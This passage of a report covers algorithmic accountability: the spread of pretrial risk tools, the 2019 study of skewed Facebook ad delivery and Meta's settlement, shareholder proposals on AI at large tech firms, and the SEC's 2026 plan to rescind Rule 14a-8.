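Courts have kept adopting the tools anyway. All 58 California trial courts used one in the year to June 2025. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and New Mexico had extended it to 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists 19 counties with start dates in 2025 or 2026, 13 of them in New Mexico. Pulaski County, Arkansas, adopted the PSA in 2024. Arkansas had been one of only four states where the Philadelphia researchers had found no tool by autumn 2021.

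The campaign against the tools may have had more success locally. MacArthur Foundation's *Revealing Bias in ‘Unbiased’ Algorithms*, a funder's account of its own grantee, credits community groups that Sassaman brought together with helping to persuade governments, including Philadelphia's, to drop or delay them. It also says Movement Alliance Project helped produce a 2018 statement against the tools that more than 100 civil rights groups signed. MacArthur had also funded the use of such tools, with a $1.75 million grant that Spokane County, Washington, used to expand risk assessment in 2017. The county's jail population rose by 10 percent in the first year.

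### Who sees a job advert on Facebook

People cannot see the adverts they are not shown, so researchers had to buy adverts themselves to find out how Facebook's software distributed them. Muhammad Ali, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, did this with five co-authors for *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). Two of the co-authors, Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke, worked at Upturn.

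An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook's software then decides which members of that audience see the advert. To isolate the second step, Ali and his co-authors ran adverts for different jobs with the same target audience, so any difference in who saw them had to come from Facebook's side. Facebook told advertisers the gender and location of the people reached, but not their race. The team therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build audiences of white voters in some regions and Black voters in others. They could then infer a viewer's likely race from the region where the advert appeared.

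In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The team also found that the delivery of housing adverts was skewed.

To find out why, the researchers made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but a computer could still read the picture. Delivery was skewed in much the same way as with the visible versions. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, which suggests that Facebook's software had classified the images and predicted who would be interested. An advertiser's budget also affected who saw an ad, because advertisers compete in an auction for each user's attention, and a small budget reaches fewer of the users whom other advertisers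 also want.

The experiment is strong evidence that neutral targeting can produce a skewed audience. It doesn't show how many people missed a job or a home as a result, and its most extreme figures are not averages for Facebook as a whole.

MDF's connection to the study is weak. It named Upturn as a grantee in 2017 and placed a PhDX student there that summer, but it is not known to have funded the study. Upturn had a much larger known source of money for this kind of work in the MacArthur Foundation, whose *Upturn* records $750,000 over three years from 2017, partly to expand the group's research on the social effects of AI.

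In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing adverts and settled the case at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum (Reuters, 2022) but trivial for a company of its size. Meta also stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing adverts and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options related to characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects.

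Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The system compares the people who have seen a housing advert with the wider audience eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more similar. This addresses the problem that Ali and his co-authors measured, but the change can't be credited to their study alone, because complaints about discrimination in Facebook's adverts went back to 2016.

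Meta and the government later agreed targets for the system, and the consulting firm Guidehouse was to check compliance. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither side is known to have announced an extension or published a final assessment since that date. If the oversight has ended, outsiders may have to repeat the 2019 experiment to learn whether housing adverts still reach a skewed audience.

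## Can investors change how companies deploy AI?

Shareholders can formally ask a company about matters that outsiders have to work out by experiment, as researchers did when they bought Facebook adverts in 2019. In September 2021 the NetGain Partnership, which MDF managed, began to study whether investors could make internet platforms more accountable. The following April it commissioned research from Open MIC, a nonprofit that helps shareholders press media and technology companies, and Whistle Stop Capital, a consultancy that advises investors on social and environmental issues.

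The researchers interviewed more than 40 practitioners, analysts and observers, and studied earlier campaigns on issues such as climate change. Open MIC wrote four reports and Whistle Stop wrote three. The NetGain partnership paid for the work, so MDF's documented role was managing the partnership.

### Why an investor would care about AI

*Finance-Focused Strategies*, by Benton and Brennan, notes that most investors are not activists. They want the companies they own to succeed, and they press for social change when they expect it to raise a company's long-term value. Campaigners who want their help have to show that a change would bring in revenue, cut costs or reduce risk. Someone worried about a biased hiring tool, for example, would talk to a pension fund about lawsuits and lost customers. Managers may take the request more seriously when it comes from investors, who profit when the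 company does well.

The researchers found that technology campaigners were poorly prepared to make this case. The campaigners named concerns such as algorithmic fairness and disinformation but struggled to say what a company should measure or what result would be good enough, whereas climate campaigners can ask a company to cut its emissions by a given amount. NetGain's advisers therefore narrowed part of the project to privacy, and Whistle Stop tested sample indicators on Google, Amazon, Meta, Twitter and Yelp.

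The research found that both sellers and buyers of AI were failing to do basic checks. Ethical standards were too piecemeal or too general to keep up, and growing demand for certification risked attracting firms that would "rubber stamp" poor practice for a fee. In its September 2023 summary, NetGain Partnership warned that the 2022 research was already "dated". Since the interviews, generative AI had reached the public, leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments, and American politics had turned more hostile to environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing.

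Alissa Black, a consultant to MDF and NetGain, then moderated two webinars for funders. In the first, on 13 December 2023, Meredith Benton of Whistle Stop and two other speakers discussed how large investors shape industries and what data they would need to take digital rights into account. The second, on 2 May 2024, covered responsible technology frameworks and AI guardrails. NetGain Partnership's *NetGain Partners' Finance Focused Strategies* (2024) said the panel would debate whether such tools help, where they fall short for AI, and what else is needed. No written account of the panel's conclusions has been found. Benton and Brennan had already identified one limit, that companies can sign up to the same AI principles and behave very differently because the principles rarely come with concrete plans or reporting requirements.

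### From a complaint to a vote

Investors' most public tool is the shareholder proposal, a request that they put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, obliges companies to print qualifying proposals in the voting materials they send to shareholders. Open MIC's *Shareholder Engagement in Tech* (2022) describes how it works:

1. An investor needs to have held at least $25,000 of the company's shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Most investors try to talk to the company first and file only if that fails.
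2. The investor submits a text that sets out a problem and suggests a course of action, such as a report by the board.
3. The company may offer a concession, in which case the investor often withdraws the proposal. It may also try to exclude the proposal. Until late 2025 that usually meant asking staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to confirm that they would not object. The investor could argue back.
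4. If the proposal survives, it goes into the voting materials, and both sides lobby the big fund managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about 20% to 25% of shareholder votes at the largest US companies.
5. Shareholders vote at the meeting. Nearly all proposals are advisory, so the board decides how to respond even if a majority votes in favour.

A board can therefore lose a vote and change nothing. Open MIC argues that a large protest vote is hard to ignore because directors have a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. It quotes Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, who thinks boards must address any proposal that wins 20% or 30% of the vote. Benton and Brennan were less confident. They counted 34 proposals with majority support in 2022, up from fewer than ten three years earlier, and worried that boards would get used to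 losing.

Fund managers were also becoming harder to persuade. Average support for proposals fell from more than 36% in 2021 to under 27% in 2022. BlackRock complained that many proposals were "too prescriptive" and amounted to micromanaging companies. An executive at another large manager told Open MIC that there were so many proposals that companies and investors might stop paying attention.

### Open MIC's record on AI

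Open MIC helped organise the votes below. Amazon reported the 2019 results, and the later figures come from Open MIC. "Independent" votes exclude those cast by company insiders.

| Company and year | Request | Filed by | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2019 | Stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board finds it does not endanger civil rights | Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood | 2.4% of votes |
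| Amazon, 2019 | Commission an independent study of the same technology | Harrington Investments | 27.5% of votes |
| Axon, 2023 | Abandon AI-assisted Taser drones for schools and other public places | Open MIC | Nearly 14% of independent votes |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Arjuna Capital, Open MIC and partners | Over 21% of votes |
| Meta, 2024 | The same report | Arjuna Capital, Open MIC and partners | 53.6% of independent votes |
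| Alphabet, 2024 | The same report | Arjuna Capital, Open MIC and partners | 45.7% of independent votes |

The two Amazon votes are the most instructive, because the same shareholders considered the same product on the same day. The proposal for a study received more than eleven times as many votes as the proposal to halt sales. Benton and Brennan's account of investors explains the gap. Investors seldom think they can run a company better than its managers, but they want to know that the managers have noticed a risk.

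Amazon stopped letting police use its facial recognition software in June 2020, at first for a year and later indefinitely. Shareholder votes may have contributed, but the company acted during the protests over George Floyd's murder, days after IBM decided to leave the facial recognition business. Investors were not satisfied, and in 2020 the Sisters of St. Joseph and others asked Amazon to review how it checks whether customers use its products to violate human rights. Amazon tried and failed to block the proposal. The American Baptist Home Mission Society put a similar request to Amazon's shareholders in 2023, and Open MIC ran digital ads supporting it.

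Microsoft made a clearer concession. In June 2021 a group of faith-based investors, with Open MIC's support, submitted a shareholder proposal asking for an independent review of how well the company followed its human rights policy in its products and government contracts. They withdrew it that October after Microsoft agreed to an outside assessment of its work with police, immigration authorities and other agencies. The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the assessment. The investors got the review they had asked for without a vote, but they had not asked Microsoft to end any contract.

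The misinformation proposals of 2023 and 2024 have fewer reported results. Open MIC reports no change at Microsoft, Meta or Alphabet because of them. The effect of misinformation on elections is also doubtful, as Simon and Altay argued. The filers could still argue that misinformation exposes a company to lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation, since those risks exist whether or not a fake video has ever changed an election result.

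In 2025 Open MIC turned to AI's energy use. It supported Trillium Asset Management and Zevin Asset Management, which asked Alphabet in a shareholder proposal how it would meet its 2030 climate goals while its data centres used ever more electricity. Open MIC gives no vote share for that proposal. It lists the misinformation campaign as current up to 2026 but records no vote from this year.

MDF's link to these campaigns is limited. Open MIC was a Tech Exchange host between 2017 and 2019, a period that overlaps with the first Amazon proposals, but there is no evidence that its technologists worked on them or that MDF paid for the later campaigns.

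### When the founder has most of the votes

Neither Meta nor Alphabet was at risk of losing a shareholder vote in 2024, because their founders and other insiders hold shares with extra votes. Benton and Brennan call such share structures the "greatest barrier" to using investor pressure on technology companies.

Suppose insiders at a company hold 60% of the votes and outside investors hold the other 40%. Every share is voted on a proposal to audit the company's hiring software, and all the insiders vote against it. If the proposal gets 20% of the total vote, half of the outside votes supported it, but it still fails by 80% to 20%. Even if every outsider had supported it, it would have lost by 60% to 40%.

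The published total can understate outside support even more when some outsiders do not vote. If outsiders cast only 30 of their 40 votes, the total falls to 90, and a 20% result represents 18 votes for the audit. Those 18 votes are 60% of the outside votes cast. Companies do not have to publish results by class of share, so figures for "independent" support are estimates based on assumptions about how insiders voted.

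Open MIC's 2022 report describes a shareholder proposal at Meta that year for an assessment of how the company's advert targeting affected human rights. The proposal failed, although it won 78% of the votes excluding Mark Zuckerberg's shares. The Justice Department's lawsuit over housing adverts did secure changes, which Zuckerberg could not use his votes to block.

Investors cannot file these proposals at privately held companies, which in 2023 included OpenAI and Anthropic. The research for NetGain therefore recommended trying to persuade venture capital firms, which have influence while a start-up is still young. Benton and Brennan acknowledged that investors in those firms tend to be passive, partly because they fear missing the next popular deal.

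### Profit, rights and paperwork

Open MIC concedes in its own report that companies can profit from harming people. It describes facial recognition and surveillance tools as profitable despite what it considers inherent violations of human rights. It adds that such harms arguably aren't financial risks unless a scandal seriously damages a company's reputation. A campaign that relies on appeals to long-term value can therefore do little for people harmed by a product that stays profitable.

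Campaigners argue that investors have two reasons to push companies to change how they deploy AI. The first is that abuses eventually damage a brand. An organiser told Open MIC that this argument works best against companies that sell directly to consumers, which makes it less useful against those that sell software to police forces or employers. Open MIC gave the second reason in a 2022 comment to the Federal Trade Commission on data abuses: one company may profit by pushing costs onto the rest of the economy, leaving an investor with a broad portfolio worse off overall. This reasoning is sound where the costs are large and fall on other businesses. But when an algorithm wrongly rejects someone for a job, that person bears most of the loss, and it will barely affect a pension fund's returns.

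Companies may also respond only with a document. Isedua Oribhabor of the digital rights group Access Now told Open MIC that big technology companies had learned to "tick these boxes" while doing the opposite in practice. Benton and Brennan cite Apple, which told investors in 2022 that it did not use non-disclosure agreements to stop employees from speaking about workplace conditions. An employee then showed the press a contract in which Apple had tried to do so.

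Benton and Brennan still defend reports, because a company has to investigate a subject to write about it and must then put its position on the record. The Apple employee could expose a contradiction only because Apple had made a public statement. Without a check of this kind, a report on AI is mostly evidence of what a company is willing to say. Outside measurement can also provide that check. The Environmental Defense Fund flew over gas fields to measure methane leaks, and its results contradicted what companies had told the government. Investors used the discrepancy to demand better monitoring. An experiment like the one on Facebook's adverts could test a company's claims about its algorithms in the same way.

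### The rule may disappear

All of this depends on a rule that the SEC now wants to abolish. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals*, traces the agency's retreat to November 2025, when its staff said they would stop giving their views on most company requests to exclude proposals for the 2025-26 season. The staff made the change permanent in August 2026. According to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*, the SEC's chairman had said that none of the "dire predictions" about the first season came true. Investors who think a company has wrongly excluded their proposal now have little choice but to go to court.

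On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. The main reason given in the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) is that the rule exceeds the powers Congress granted. The agency also argues that the rule forces it to make judgements about state law and has held back the development of that law. Without the rule, state law and each company's governing documents would decide whether shareholders can get a proposal onto the ballot. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* notes that no state currently requires companies to publish proposals.

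The SEC's plan would also affect investors who raise a proposal at the meeting after management has left it out of its materials. Many shareholders let management vote on their behalf, and management could use those votes on such proposals unless a shareholder had ticked a box to prevent it.

In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the plan, McRitchie (2026) says the SEC expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but doesn't estimate the value of the rule's benefits. He cites research in which a company's share price rose 1.3% more than market movements would predict when a governance proposal passed. His criticism of the SEC's calculation is fair, but the research is weaker support for AI proposals because it covered matters such as shareholders' rights, and few AI proposals have passed.

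Comments on the plan closed on 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season of annual meetings. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) cites experts who say lawsuits might then pause the change. Investors could still write to companies, meet their managers, sell their shares or sue. But they would find it harder to repeat what happened at Microsoft in 2021, when the company agreed to an assessment after a proposal had been filed and only weeks before a public vote was due.
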